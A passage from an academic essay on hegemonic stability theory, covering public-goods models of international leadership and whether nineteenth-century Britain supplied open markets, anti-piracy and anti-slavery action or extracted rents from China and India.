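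Gowa also used a model in which a chain store faces possible rivals in many towns. A price war in one town costs the chain more than sharing the market there would. But an early price war may keep other rivals out if they are unsure how aggressive the chain is. A large trading state likewise deals with many smaller ones in turn, so it may accept a loss in one dispute for the sake of its reputation in later ones. It might retaliate even when the dispute alone would not justify it, or refrain from exploiting a weak partner because other states are watching.

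Reputation depends on information, and governments can hide protection in subsidies or in safety rules written to suit domestic producers. Economists had studied a similar problem among firms that agree to keep prices high but secretly offer discounts. A state can exclude a cheat from its market only if it knows who cheated. Punishment also burdens the state that imposes it, so every state would prefer that another one did it. Enforcing access to an excludable good can therefore create a public-goods problem.

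Gowa warned that relying on reputation is also dangerous, because a government known to judge others by their past behaviour invites them to build up its trust and then cheat it. She thought the theory's most serious flaw was that it neglected power politics, since income from trade can pay for a rival's army. Two states could in principle divide the gains so that neither became relatively stronger, but each would have to know how the other valued every possible bargain, which Gowa thought very unlikely.

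Her reply defends the public-goods model better than it defends hegemony. She gives reasons why a dominant state might hold back from exploiting its market, and why cooperation is difficult even when states can exclude one another. She does not show that overcoming this difficulty requires a single leader.

### The smallest group that can pay

Several states can sometimes supply a true public good without a hegemon. A k-group is the smallest set of states that would gain by supplying the good together even if everyone else free rides. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who used k for the number of people who must cooperate before cooperation benefits them. Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough to supply the good alone, is the case where k is one.

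Take again the good that costs 10 and yields benefits worth 20, and suppose that three states now have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of world income. Their benefits are 8, 6 and 6. None of them will pay 10 alone, so there is no hegemon in the economic sense. Any two of them can gain by paying together:

| Who pays | Their combined benefit | Cost | Their net gain | Free rider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
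| The states with 40 and 30 per cent | 14 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The two states with 30 per cent | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All three | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |

If the largest state and one of the others pay, both come out ahead as long as the largest state pays more than 4 and less than 8. At 4 its partner only breaks even, and at 8 the largest state does. The two states would have to bargain over how to divide the cost within that range.

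The harder problem is deciding which states pay. Any two can cover the cost, and the one that stays out does better than either that pays, so each has a reason to wait for the other two. A more expensive good can be easier to organise because it removes this reason to wait. If the same good cost 15, no two states could cover it, so all three would have to contribute. Together they would still gain 5, and none could expect the good to appear without its own help.

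Gowa doubted that small groups reach agreement as easily as the critics assumed. The economics of oligopoly describes many markets where a few large firms would gain from cooperating but cannot agree on terms. The main economic powers faced this problem in the 1980s when they tried to manage exchange rates together. Hausken and Plümper report that a first draft assigned half of the currency intervention to the European countries and a quarter each to the United States and Japan. The compromise was 40 per cent for Europe and 30 per cent for each of the others.

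The countries did reach that compromise, however, and they had been meeting regularly since the 1970s. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers replaced the United States as the hegemon in the middle of that decade. The obvious candidate is the group now called the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada). Bailin considered the world's main financial institutions too large and inflexible to deal with global crises. The G7 looks like a k-group, although the United States still had by far the world's largest economy. Its record shows that a few states can share leadership, but leaves open how they would manage without a very large partner.

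### Why decline may help

Snidal went further, using simple formal models to find that a hegemon's decline can lead to an outcome that is better for states as a whole, and better distributed among them, than when the hegemon was most powerful.

Extending the example shows how this can happen. Suppose states can supply either the basic good, which costs 10 and yields 20, or a larger version that costs 18 and yields 32. The larger version adds 12 in benefits for an extra cost of 8, so the world as a whole would gain from it. But a hegemon with 60 per cent of world income receives only 7.2 of the added benefits, less than the extra cost, so it supplies only the basic good.

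The hegemon's share then falls to 40 per cent and each of the other two states grows from 20 to 30. No state will now pay for even the basic good alone, so they have to negotiate. Once they do, they can count the benefits to all three and will want the larger version. If they divide its cost in proportion to their income, everyone gains:

| | Hegemon with 60 per cent pays alone | All three share the cost after its decline |
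|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 20 | 32 |
| Total cost | 10 | 18 |
| Largest state's net gain | 2 | 5.6 |
| Each other state's net gain | 4 | 4.2 |
| World's net gain | 10 | 14 |

A hegemon's generosity gives other states less reason to organise, because they receive the basic good without contributing. When the hegemon declines, that good is at risk, and free riders must help provide it or lose it. Decline may also help weaker states in a coercive order, because the hegemon finds it harder to dictate how much they contribute.

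The result depends heavily on how states behave before and after the decline. While the hegemon was still supplying the basic good, the other two states could have offered it 1 toward the improvement. Together with the hegemon's own benefit of 7.2, this would have covered the cost of 8. The improvement was worth 4.8 to the other two, so they would have been 3.8 better off after contributing. The larger version was therefore available before the decline if the states could bargain, and without bargaining the decline might leave them with no good at all.

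Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but judged his defence of it ill-founded. They offered a new model that supported the conclusion on what they considered better theoretical grounds. To their surprise, the model also implied that the hegemon itself may gain from its decline. In their example, the former leader's net gain rises from 2 to 5.6 because it receives a better good and no longer bears the whole cost.

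The example also leaves out what states spend on negotiating and monitoring an agreement. The world's net gain rises by 4 when the three states cooperate, so spending more than 4 would cancel the improvement. Whether decline helps in a real case depends on that spending, which none of these models measures.

### Keohane on institutions that outlast their founder

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* offered a reason why states might reach agreement with little effort. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) had tried to explain why cooperation among states lasts when realist theory expects conflict. He found an explanation in transaction costs, the effort of finding partners, striking bargains and checking that others keep them. Keohane later recalled that he first heard of the idea at a conference in Minnesota where Kindleberger was speaking.

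International institutions reduce these costs. They give governments a regular place to negotiate, make rules explicit and help show who has broken them. They also let governments deal with one another repeatedly, which changes the prisoners' dilemma.

Suppose that two states each gain 3 a year if both keep their markets open. A state that cheats gains 5 until the other notices, and after that both gain only 1 a year. Let d be the value a government puts on next year's gain compared with this year's, so that a d of 0.9 means it counts 10 next year as worth 9 today. If the other state notices within a year, honesty pays when:

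3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

Honesty is the better choice when d is at least 0.5. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the cheating state gets 5 twice, and honesty is better only when d is at least about 0.71. An institution that halves the time to detection therefore lets less patient governments cooperate. Neither state needs to be larger than the other.

Keohane thought that creating an institution usually takes a difficult joint effort, and he accepted that American dominance had made it easier to create the postwar ones. But maintaining an institution is easier than building it. Members have already finished the negotiations, their officials know the rules, and starting again would mean reopening every old dispute. A group of equal states may therefore be able to maintain rules that it could not have created.

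van Ham (1992), in *The lack of a Big Bully*, explains how this argument applies to the former hegemon. In work that Keohane wrote with Joseph Nye, a regime gradually becomes partly independent of the state that set it up, and may even begin to work against that state. Neorealists, who explain states' behaviour by the distribution of power, expect the founder to leave at that point. Keohane and Nye expected it to stay, because its interests had become entangled with those of the other members and it no longer had the power to build a replacement.

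Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, recalled arguing in a paper published just before the book that the United States had already lost its ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. He had also expected "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest in leadership. If he was right about the loss of power, the survival of the trading and monetary institutions supports his theory.

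Russett (1985), in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony*, called Keohane's book the most sophisticated version of hegemonic stability theory, but doubted its premise that American hegemony had ended. If the United States was still dominant in the 1980s, its institutions had not yet been tested without a hegemon, and their survival was weak evidence for Keohane's argument. That argument is also about a founder that stays because staying serves its interests. It is less reassuring about a founder that decides to leave while still strong enough to do without the institution.

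### Joint leadership after 1970

Hausken and Plümper modelled the shift from a single leader to a group, with the United States, the European Community and Japan as the three actors. The United States can pay for a public good alone, share the cost or follow, while the other two can only share or follow. Each actor's benefit is its percentage of the combined economy of the OECD, a group of rich countries, divided by ten. The good costs 4.2 if one state provides it. If two states lead jointly, coordination adds 2.4, and each pays half of the 6.6 total.

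In 1960 the United States had 50 per cent of the OECD economy, so its benefit was 5, and it gained 0.8 by paying the whole cost of leadership. Under joint leadership its cost would have been 3.3, leaving a gain of 1.7. But the European Community gained 3.5 by following and would have gained only 0.2 by sharing the cost, so it had little reason to help.

| Net gain | US pays alone | US and Europe share | Nobody pays |
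|---|---|---|---|
| **1960** | | | |
| United States | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| European Community | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **1975** | | | |
| United States | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| European Community | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

By 1975 the American share had fallen to 40 per cent, and the United States would have lost 0.2 by contributing alone. Two outcomes were then stable, meaning that no actor could do better by changing only its own policy. In one, the United States and Europe both contributed. In the other, nobody did, because anyone contributing alone would have lost. Hausken and Plümper interpret the years from 1970 to 1975, when the Bretton Woods system collapsed, as a period in which nobody contributed. They think joint leadership gradually emerged afterwards.

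The model supports Snidal's claim that a group can replace a hegemon, but the total gain is smaller under joint leadership. The three actors gain a total of 4.8 in either year when the United States pays alone, but only 2.4 when two of them share the cost, because coordination uses up the rest. In 1975, joint leadership is still better than nothing.

These figures illustrate a mechanism but cannot date a turning point. Hausken and Plümper chose the cost of 4.2 and concede that nobody can measure the real cost exactly. At 4.2, the United States stops paying alone when its share of the OECD economy drops below 42 per cent, in about 1968. A slightly different cost would move that date by years. The model also failed to predict Japan's smooth cooperation in the 1980s, which Hausken and Plümper suggest American pressure might explain.

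The same calculation shows why an emergency is dangerous for a group. A crisis increases the resources needed to provide the public good, so a state that could provide it alone in normal conditions may now need partners, and must find them when delay does most harm. Lower coordination costs reduce the danger. In one version of the model without these costs, the outcome in which no state contributes is no longer stable, because the United States would rather provide the good alone than lose it. But several different pairs of states could then lead, and each government would prefer to leave the job to the others.

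### Large leaders and narrow coalitions

In the model of Stone and colleagues, states contribute to a public good year after year. The leader chooses which states to ask and how much effort to demand. A state of size w that exerts effort a adds waᵇ to the good and gives up aᶜ, where b is less than 1 and c is greater than 1. Each additional unit of effort therefore adds less to the good and takes more from the state. If a member fails to contribute, the leader is supposed to halt production for a while as punishment.

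If the leader demands more of members, small states leave the coalition. A small state gives up as much as a large one for the same effort but adds less to the total, so it has more to gain from free riding. The leader can therefore have a deep agreement among a few large states or a shallow one that many will join. This choice often arises in environmental treaties. It also arises in the enlargement of the European Union, where Britain traditionally preferred wider membership and looser cooperation.

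A larger leader wants more effort from its partners but has more difficulty threatening them, because it values the good so highly that it would rather continue without a small defector than stop production to punish it. Small states understand this and free ride. A smaller leader depends more on its partners, so its threat to stop if they don't contribute is more credible. It also asks for less and attracts a wider group.

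Stone and colleagues tested the pattern on thousands of randomly generated sets of states. They increased the leader's size from about a third to half of the other states' combined size. Where the other states were few and fairly equal, the effort demanded rose from 5.04 to 7.40, and the coalition shrank from about 62 to 54 per cent of the other states' combined size. Where there were many small states, the effort demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, and the coalition shrank from 44 to 32 per cent. These are averages, and in some cases a larger coalition also made a larger effort.

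The largest leaders may give up on public goods altogether. If a leader can practically exclude free riders, even small states have a reason to contribute, and the leader no longer has to make a threat that others won't believe. Stone and colleagues find that above a certain size a leader prefers to discriminate, and they see this in American trade policy in the 1930s, when the United States, a new industrial giant, made deals with one country at a time. They also find that where exclusion is impractical, large leaders are the most willing to build international institutions. Institutions make it possible to detect cheating sooner, which helps large leaders because they have such trouble deterring free riders by themselves.

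This reverses the usual puzzle about American power. Keohane had asked how cooperation could continue after hegemony. Stone and colleagues argue that cooperation becomes easier as the leader declines, so they have to explain why the United States built so many open institutions when it was strongest. They attribute this to the Cold War, when Washington needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union and could not risk alienating them by discriminating, so it paid for institutions that made broad cooperation work.

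That answer is plausible, but it comes from outside the model, which includes no rival power. Two of the model's assumptions also weaken its challenge to the original theory. The first is that every state's size is at most 1, so even the leader always loses by contributing alone. This rules out Olson's privileged group, which was the economic basis of the case for a hegemon. The second is that every member of a coalition must make the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that with a separate quota for each country, the best arrangement would include everyone. They defend equal effort as the way most international agreements work, but a powerful leader may be able to bargain for exceptions.

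Hausken and Plümper's hegemon can pay for the good alone and stops when its share becomes too small, whereas the leader in *Choosing How to Cooperate* always needs help and finds it harder to get on a broad scale as it grows. The first kind of leader is more likely where one large economy can provide a good cheaply, as the Federal Reserve did with its dollar loans. Negotiated tariff cuts are closer to the second model, since no country can open the world's markets by opening only its own.

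### When the largest state is indispensable

Kindleberger's claim that stability needs one stabilizer is too strong as a general rule, but it holds under two fairly precise conditions. A leader that receives a share s of the total benefit B will provide stability alone if sB is greater than the cost, C. Stability depends on the leader only if the other states could not gain by providing it together, which means that (1 − s)B is less than C.

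These conditions can require very different shares of the benefit. If a good costs 10 and yields 40 in total, a state that receives more than 25 per cent of the benefit will pay for it alone. The others could still replace that state unless its share exceeded 75 per cent. If the good yields only 12, the others cannot replace a state with more than about 17 per cent, but that state would need more than 83 per cent to pay alone. Very valuable goods are therefore easy to provide with or without a leader. When the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, a group may be unable to provide the good without its largest state, even if that state cannot provide it alone.

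The calculation assumes that the other states can cooperate without difficulty. This may be nearly true in trade negotiations that last several years and use existing institutions, but hardly in a banking panic, when states have only a few days to act. Kindleberger's argument is therefore strongest for lending in a panic, although Eichengreen's evidence shows that even then leaders have often needed help.

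In fearing American decline, the founders also confused a leader becoming smaller with a leader refusing to contribute. In the original example, the good disappears if a leader with 60 per cent of world income withdraws. But if its share has already fallen to 40 per cent when it withdraws, the remaining states receive benefits of 12 and can still pay the cost of 10 themselves.

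## Did Britain supply public goods or extract rents in the nineteenth century?

Historians call the century between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and the First World War the Pax Britannica, because no other navy could match Britain's. O'Brien notes in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession* that Britain's economy, navy and public finances came out of the French wars in much better shape than those of its rivals. Kindleberger and Krasner both used the period that followed as evidence for their theories. Britain let foreigners sell in its home market without asking for anything in return, and it bore almost all the cost of ending the Atlantic slave trade. But it also opened China to trade by war and set India's tariffs with Lancashire's cotton mills in mind.

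### The home market

Britain was protectionist in 1815. Parliament had just tightened the Corn Laws, which restricted and taxed grain imports, and the law still banned the export of many machines. *The hegemon's dilemma* (Stein, 1984) cites the view that the 1815 tariff was harsher than any in the eighteenth century.

Most of the change came in the 1840s. Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative prime minister, cut many duties in 1842 and carried the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. According to the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, only a third of his party's MPs supported him, and his government fell within a month.

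The manufacturer Richard Cobden had led the Anti-Corn Law League, a mass campaign for repeal. Irwin (1989) argues in *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws* that economists' ideas also had a crucial influence on Peel, although Peel remained sceptical of their doctrine as a whole. Peel could have responded to either influence without wanting to provide the world with an open market.

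Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, used a model of the British economy of 1841, with 18 industries, to estimate who gained and lost from removing a 28 per cent duty on imported grain. In the model, Britain is large enough to affect world prices. When it buys more wheat, the price of foreign wheat rises by 6 to 9 per cent. It also has to export more to pay for the wheat, which lowers the price of its textiles.

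| Group | Estimated effect of repeal |
|---|---|
| Landowners | Income about 4 per cent lower |
| Workers and owners of capital | Income about 1 per cent higher |
| Richest 10 per cent of earners | 1.4 per cent worse off |
| Other 90 per cent | 0.3 to 0.6 per cent better off |
| Britain as a whole | Roughly unchanged, perhaps 0.1 per cent worse off |

Poorer households gained from the repeal of the Corn Laws because they spent so much of their income on food. Britain as a whole gained by using its land and labour more efficiently, but lost about as much because its export prices fell relative to its import prices.

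Those worse prices benefited foreigners. Farmers in Prussia and the United States sold more wheat at a better price, and foreign customers got cheaper cloth. Irwin and Chepeliev also simulated the wider tariff cuts of the following decades, which reduced Britain's average tariff by about two-thirds. They found that these cuts lowered British export prices by 3 to 6 per cent relative to import prices and left the country 0.1 to 0.6 per cent worse off. Imports were worth about 15 per cent of national income, so a price change of that size transferred very roughly 0.5 to 0.9 per cent of British income to other countries. Greater efficiency at home offset much of that loss.

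Britain's open market was benevolent leadership if judged by who paid for it, though it cost Britain little. Foreign producers could sell there whether or not their own governments cut tariffs, so those governments could free ride, and many did. Within Britain, landowners bore the main cost.

The model predicts a fall of about 11 per cent in grain production, which is fairly close to the 13 per cent fall in British wheat production between 1845 and 1849. The effect on prices is harder to check because the potato famine pushed grain prices up as the duties were coming down. The model also leaves out slower effects, such as any increase in innovation.

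### The treaty with France

In January 1860 Cobden and the French economist Michel Chevalier concluded a trade treaty between their countries, which both governments hoped would also ease tension over French policy in Italy. France lowered duties on goods such as steam engines and leather, Britain lowered duties on wine and Parisian luxuries, and each promised the other most-favoured-nation treatment. Other European countries feared losing sales to Britain and France and negotiated similar treaties, and textbooks came to date European free trade from 1860.

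*Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?* (Accominotti and Flandreau, 2006) finds no sign of this turning point in the trade figures. Annual growth in European exports rose from about 3.7 per cent in the 1840s to 5.4 per cent in the 1850s, then fell to 4.9 per cent in the 1860s and 3.0 per cent in the 1870s. Tariffs had also been falling across much of Europe well before the treaty, and France had made many cuts of its own since 1840.

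They then compared trade between pairs of about thirty countries at five dates from 1850 to 1870, allowing for national income, distance, shared borders and shared languages. Pairs that had signed a treaty did not trade noticeably more than other pairs. Britain imported an unusual amount from France after 1860, but it had also done so before.

One of their measures of protection, customs revenue divided by the value of imports, has a known weakness. A ban on imports yields no revenue, so a country that replaces a ban with a high duty appears to become more protectionist. France had many such bans. The American Civil War also held back trade in the early 1860s. Neither problem undermines the comparison between pairs of countries, which uses actual trade and controls for changes that affected all countries in the same year. The treaties do seem to have increased exports of the goods they covered,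 so they may have changed what countries traded more than how much.

These results also weaken the claim that Britain led Europe toward free trade. Accominotti and Flandreau found that British tariffs fell much as those of other large European traders did, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland were already more open. Their figures may understate Britain's openness, because they count its heavy duties on drink and tobacco, which it kept for revenue. But the economic historian John Nye has pointed out that the wine duties taxed one of France's most important exports.

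### Why European governments could refuse

If Britain sustained an open trading system, we should find evidence that British governments persuaded, paid or threatened others to join it. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, concluded that Britain's behaviour was generally inconsistent with the theory. In a standard history of British commercial policy, he found only one clear case of a threat that linked trade to security. In 1836 Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised its tariffs anyway.

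The warning was hard to believe, because Britain had its own reasons for keeping Portugal free of Spanish or French control and could not easily withdraw its protection. Britain had no more success with the Zollverein, the German customs union, which began taxing imported pig iron in 1844 over British objections.

McKeown proposed a "political business cycle" instead, in which changing economic conditions alter the political pressure on governments to raise or lower tariffs. Stein replied that this can explain why markets close while a hegemon is still dominant, but not why the hegemon wants openness in good times.

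O'Brien and Pigman (1992), in *Free trade, British hegemony and the international economic order*, are also sceptical. They call British provision of public goods a "notion" that became a textbook generalisation, and trace it to Kindleberger's work on the Depression. They cite estimates that in 1902, more than half a century after repeal, tariffs on manufactured goods averaged 131 per cent in Russia, 71 per cent in the United States, 32 per cent in France and 25 per cent in Germany. Lacher and Germann (2012), in *Before Hegemony*, summarise critics as saying that the theory never showed how Britain's economic weight produced an open order among other states.

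Britain had weakened its bargaining position by opening its market without conditions, which left it little to offer in exchange for foreign tariff cuts. Stein sees this as a general difficulty for a hegemon that wants open trade, because it needs other large countries to take part and they can demand concessions for doing so. The agreements of the 1860s therefore favoured the followers. Britain extended its 1860 tariff cuts to every country, whereas France limited its own to countries that signed treaties.

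In Stein's view, such bargains freed trade among a group of European states and legitimised discrimination against those outside it. He concludes that they did not provide a collective good, though faster growth inside the group might have benefited outsiders. Accominotti and Flandreau's findings make that unlikely, since the treaties do not seem to have increased total trade even among the members.

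The United States was the most important country outside the treaty system. It sold cotton and wheat in Britain's open market while keeping its own tariffs high, and did not adopt unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment until the 1920s. Many of the higher farm duties that European countries imposed late in the century fell on American grain. Stein therefore thinks the treaty system survived the 1880s better than is usually assumed, even as Britain's economic lead was shrinking.

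### Pirates

Safe seas are closer to a true public good than open markets are, because a merchant ship benefits from the absence of pirates even if its own country has no navy.

Other states joined Britain in supplying one public good, protection from North African raiders. The United States had already fought its own wars against the raiders when a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers in 1816 and forced its ruler to free his Christian captives. France conquered Algiers in 1830.

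British officials also decided who counted as a pirate. In 1819 and 1820 an expedition from British India destroyed the fleet of the Qawasim, an Arab seafaring power in the Persian Gulf, and made the local rulers sign a treaty renouncing piracy. The historian Sultan al-Qasimi, who is also the ruler of Sharjah, argued in *The Myth of Arab Piracy in the Gulf* (1986) that the East India Company had exaggerated the danger in order to take over the Gulf's trade. British crews had a financial reason to use the word "pirate" freely, because between 1825 and 1850 they could claim £20 for each pirate they killed or captured.

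### The slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost far more. British ships carried about half of all captives taken across the Atlantic in the years before 1807. Parliament abolished the British trade that year, expecting other countries to follow. Few did in practice, and slave ships carried an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They compare that expense with rich countries' development aid between 1975 and 1996, which averaged 0.23 per cent of national product, excluding aid tied to the donor's own exports.

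| Source of British loss | Per cent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade and goods supplied to it | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

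The items add up to 1.95, 0.17 more than Kaufmann and Pape's total. The difference equals the entry for West African exports, so Kaufmann and Pape may already have counted those exports under the slave trade.

The navy and diplomacy accounted for only a small part of the total. Most of it was income Britain gave up by leaving the profitable slave trade and then freeing its own slaves in the 1830s. Giving up the profits of slavery may not be a contribution to the world in the same sense as sending a fleet. The £20 million in compensation was also partly a transfer within Britain, because many of the planters were landlords living there. The 0.05 per cent is a better guide to what Britain spent on stopping other countries' slavers, although it leaves out the lives lost and the damage to British diplomacy.

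Britain paid some countries to cooperate in suppressing the slave trade and used force against others. It gave Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty. It began searching Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent in 1845. In 1850 British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian waters, and Brazil began to enforce its ban on importing slaves.

Britain treated France differently. The two countries had agreed in 1831 to let each other's navies search suspected slave ships, but French public opinion turned against the arrangement and Britain accepted its suspension in 1845. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag.

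Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's campaign against slavery through domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the established Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and clergy who restricted Dissenters' rights at home. After the voting reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The two main parties were often closely matched, so governments found it safer to pursue the campaign than to drop it.

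Research by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), supports the view that conviction mattered. They studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main explanation for votes to keep them.

Under the public-goods model, Britain should have lost patience as other countries failed to contribute to its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that Britain became more committed instead, because foreign resistance made the campaign a matter of national pride. A joint effort might have led each country to ask whether it was paying more than its share.

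They also think international institutions contributed little to the outcome, because the law of the sea hindered Britain by protecting merchant ships from search. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives more credit to law, calling treaties and the courts that enforced them a lynchpin of the effort. Britain obtained many of those treaties by payment or pressure, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

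Some of the force also served other purposes. In 1851 the navy attacked Lagos, a slave-trading port in what is now Nigeria, and Britain annexed it ten years later. Kaufmann and Pape consider it the first of the West African bases with significant economic potential. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a critical study of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. Britain also undercut its own policy in 1846, when Parliament equalised the duties on colonial and foreign sugar. British consumers could then buy cheaper sugar from Brazil and Cuba, where planters were still importing slaves.

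### Opening markets by force

In a 1953 article, *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson challenged the belief that Britain had lost interest in empire after it adopted free trade. They argued that British governments wanted access to markets and used as much control as they needed to get it. Britain relied on influence where local rulers would keep a country open, and used force or took over the government where they would not.

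Stein counts the Ottoman Empire among the countries Britain forced open. In an 1838 treaty, the sultan gave up state trading monopolies and accepted a duty of 5 per cent on British imports, while Britain made no matching cuts. But the sultan had reason to sign, because Muhammad Ali, his rebellious governor in Egypt, depended on monopolies for much of his revenue, and the sultan needed British help against him. In 1840 British forces helped drive the Egyptian army out of Syria. The Ottomans later negotiated an increase in the import duty to 8 per cent.

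China had no such reason to agree. British merchants were smuggling Indian opium into the country, and in 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests. Britain went to war, and under the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 China opened five ports, ceded Hong Kong and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, which covered the lost opium and the cost of the British expedition. Further agreements fixed Chinese import duties at about 5 per cent and put British residents in China under British law. China did not regain full control of its tariff for almost ninety years.

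Britain paid to open China's ports but did not stop other trading nations from sharing the benefit. The United States and France obtained similar access through their own treaties in 1844. China bore the losses and also had to compensate Britain, which had inflicted them. Some Chinese merchants prospered in the newly opened ports, but it is hard to see what service to China could have justified the payment.

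The historian D. C. M. Platt objected that Gallagher and Robinson greatly exaggerated how eager British governments were to intervene. In his account, the Foreign Office usually asked only that British merchants be treated the same as other foreigners, and it was reluctant to rescue investors who had made bad loans. Gallagher and Robinson's argument is also hard to disprove, because they treat annexing a country and leaving it independent as signs of the same policy. The wars with China are strong evidence for their argument, but British restraint in much of Latin America supports it less.

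### India's tariff and payments

Britain did not have to negotiate with India, because officials in London supervised the Indian government. Lancashire sold more cotton cloth to India than to any other country, and its members of parliament could put pressure on those officials.

India charged a 5 per cent duty on imported cotton cloth for most of the 1860s and 1870s to raise revenue. Lancashire's manufacturers complained that it protected the new mills in Bombay, and the Indian government abolished it in 1882. In 1894 a shortage of money forced the government to restore the duty. This time London required a matching tax on competing Indian goods, and from 1896 imported cloth and Indian mill cloth were both taxed at 3.5 per cent. The tax on Indian mills lasted until the mid-1920s.

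The arrangement did not discriminate in Britain's favour, since other countries' cloth could enter India on the same terms. Indian consumers also benefited from cheap cloth. But while the United States and Germany protected their new industries and sold freely in Britain, Indian mill owners had no government that could protect them.

India also made regular payments to London, known as the Home Charges, of about £17 million a year around 1900. They covered interest on debt and railway investment, pensions for former officials, military supplies and the costs of the India Office. The Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji called such transfers a drain on the country. Some of the money paid for railways that India used, so the total overstates the rent. Other items, such as pensions for British officials whom Indians had not chosen to employ, are much easier to classify as rent. The economic historian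 Angus Maddison put the drain, measured by India's export surplus, at roughly 1 per cent of Indian national income.

These payments helped Britain keep its home market open. Britain bought more from the United States and much of Europe than it sold to them. India had a surplus with those regions and a deficit with Britain, so money India earned abroad flowed to London. The economic historian S. B. Saul estimated that India financed more than two-fifths of Britain's deficits with other countries before 1914. American and German exporters' access to the British market and the strength of sterling under the gold standard therefore depended partly on India, whose tariff and payments Britain controlled.

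### What the empire cost and returned

Britain could extract wealth from its colonies without the empire making the country as a whole richer. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback examined the accounts of hundreds of British companies. They found that investments in the empire earned more than investments at home until the mid-1880s, but less afterwards. British taxpayers spent heavily on defence, while the self-governing settler colonies contributed little. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire moved income from middle-class taxpayers to wealthier investors.

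In a 1993 article, the historian Avner Offer disputed the idea that the empire was a waste of money. He argued that Britain's defence burden was not especially heavy compared with other great powers', and that the empire repaid much of the cost with soldiers and supplies in the First World War. The disagreement is partly about what Britain would have done without an empire. It would still have needed a large navy to protect its food imports, so only part of the fleet's cost can be counted as a cost of empire.

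Indian taxpayers supported a large army, which Britain also used in China and Africa, while Canada and Australia received protection largely at British expense. Judged by who paid for defence, Britain was a benevolent leader toward its settler colonies and a coercive or extractive one toward India.

Colonies may have received something back through cheaper loans. In *The Empire Effect* (2006), Niall Ferguson and Moritz Schularick compared government bonds in London from 1880 to 1913. They found that colonies borrowed at rates about one percentage point lower than independent countries with similar finances, and that the poorest colonies gained most. Investors expected Britain to prevent a default. The lower rates saved considerable money for governments that borrowed heavily to build railways.

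Olivier Accominotti, Marc Flandreau and Riad Rezzik objected in *The Spread of Empire* (2011) to comparing colonies with independent states. Investors judged independent states partly by their willingness to pay, but colonies could not choose whether to pay. If so, colonies' lower interest rates came partly from losing a freedom that independent governments valued. Argentina could suspend payments in a crisis and negotiate with its creditors, whereas India had to keep paying.

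### Whom did Britain compel?

Britain's dealings with France and China suggest that it bargained with states strong enough to refuse and coerced the rest. This explanation becomes circular if a state is called strong just because Britain left it alone. It is more informative if strength is judged beforehand, by a country's forces and its alternatives to British trade and protection, but several weak states then don't fit the pattern.

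| State | What Britain wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1836 | Lower tariffs | Portugal refused and Britain let it |
| Portugal, 1839 | An end to its slave trade | Britain searched Portuguese ships by force |
| Brazil, 1844 | To keep a treaty limiting tariffs | Brazil let it expire and raised tariffs |
| Brazil, 1845–1850 | An end to its slave trade | Britain used naval force |
| Argentina, 1845–1850 | Free navigation of inland rivers | Britain joined a blockade, then gave way |
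| Canada, 1859 | Low duties on British manufactures | Canada raised duties and Britain allowed it |

Even Britain's dominant navy had limits in Argentina. Britain and France could blockade Buenos Aires, but the blockade hurt British merchants too, and neither government wanted to conquer the interior. In 1849, Britain accepted that the Paraná was an Argentine river.

British influence did not always open markets. *Hegemony and the structure of international trade reassessed* finds that three important ports on the Arabian coast generally became more closed as British predominance grew. This is a problem for both the public-goods theory and the imperialism of free trade, which predict greater openness where Britain was strongest.

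Britain used force against Portugal and Brazil over the slave trade but not over tariffs. Their weakness explains why Britain could compel them, but not why it did so on only one issue. British voters had pressed for action against the slave trade for decades. Free traders had less reason to demand a war over tariffs, since they believed that a country mostly hurt itself by keeping foreign goods out. The dispute with China was different because it involved confiscated property, a valuable trade and the treatment of British subjects.

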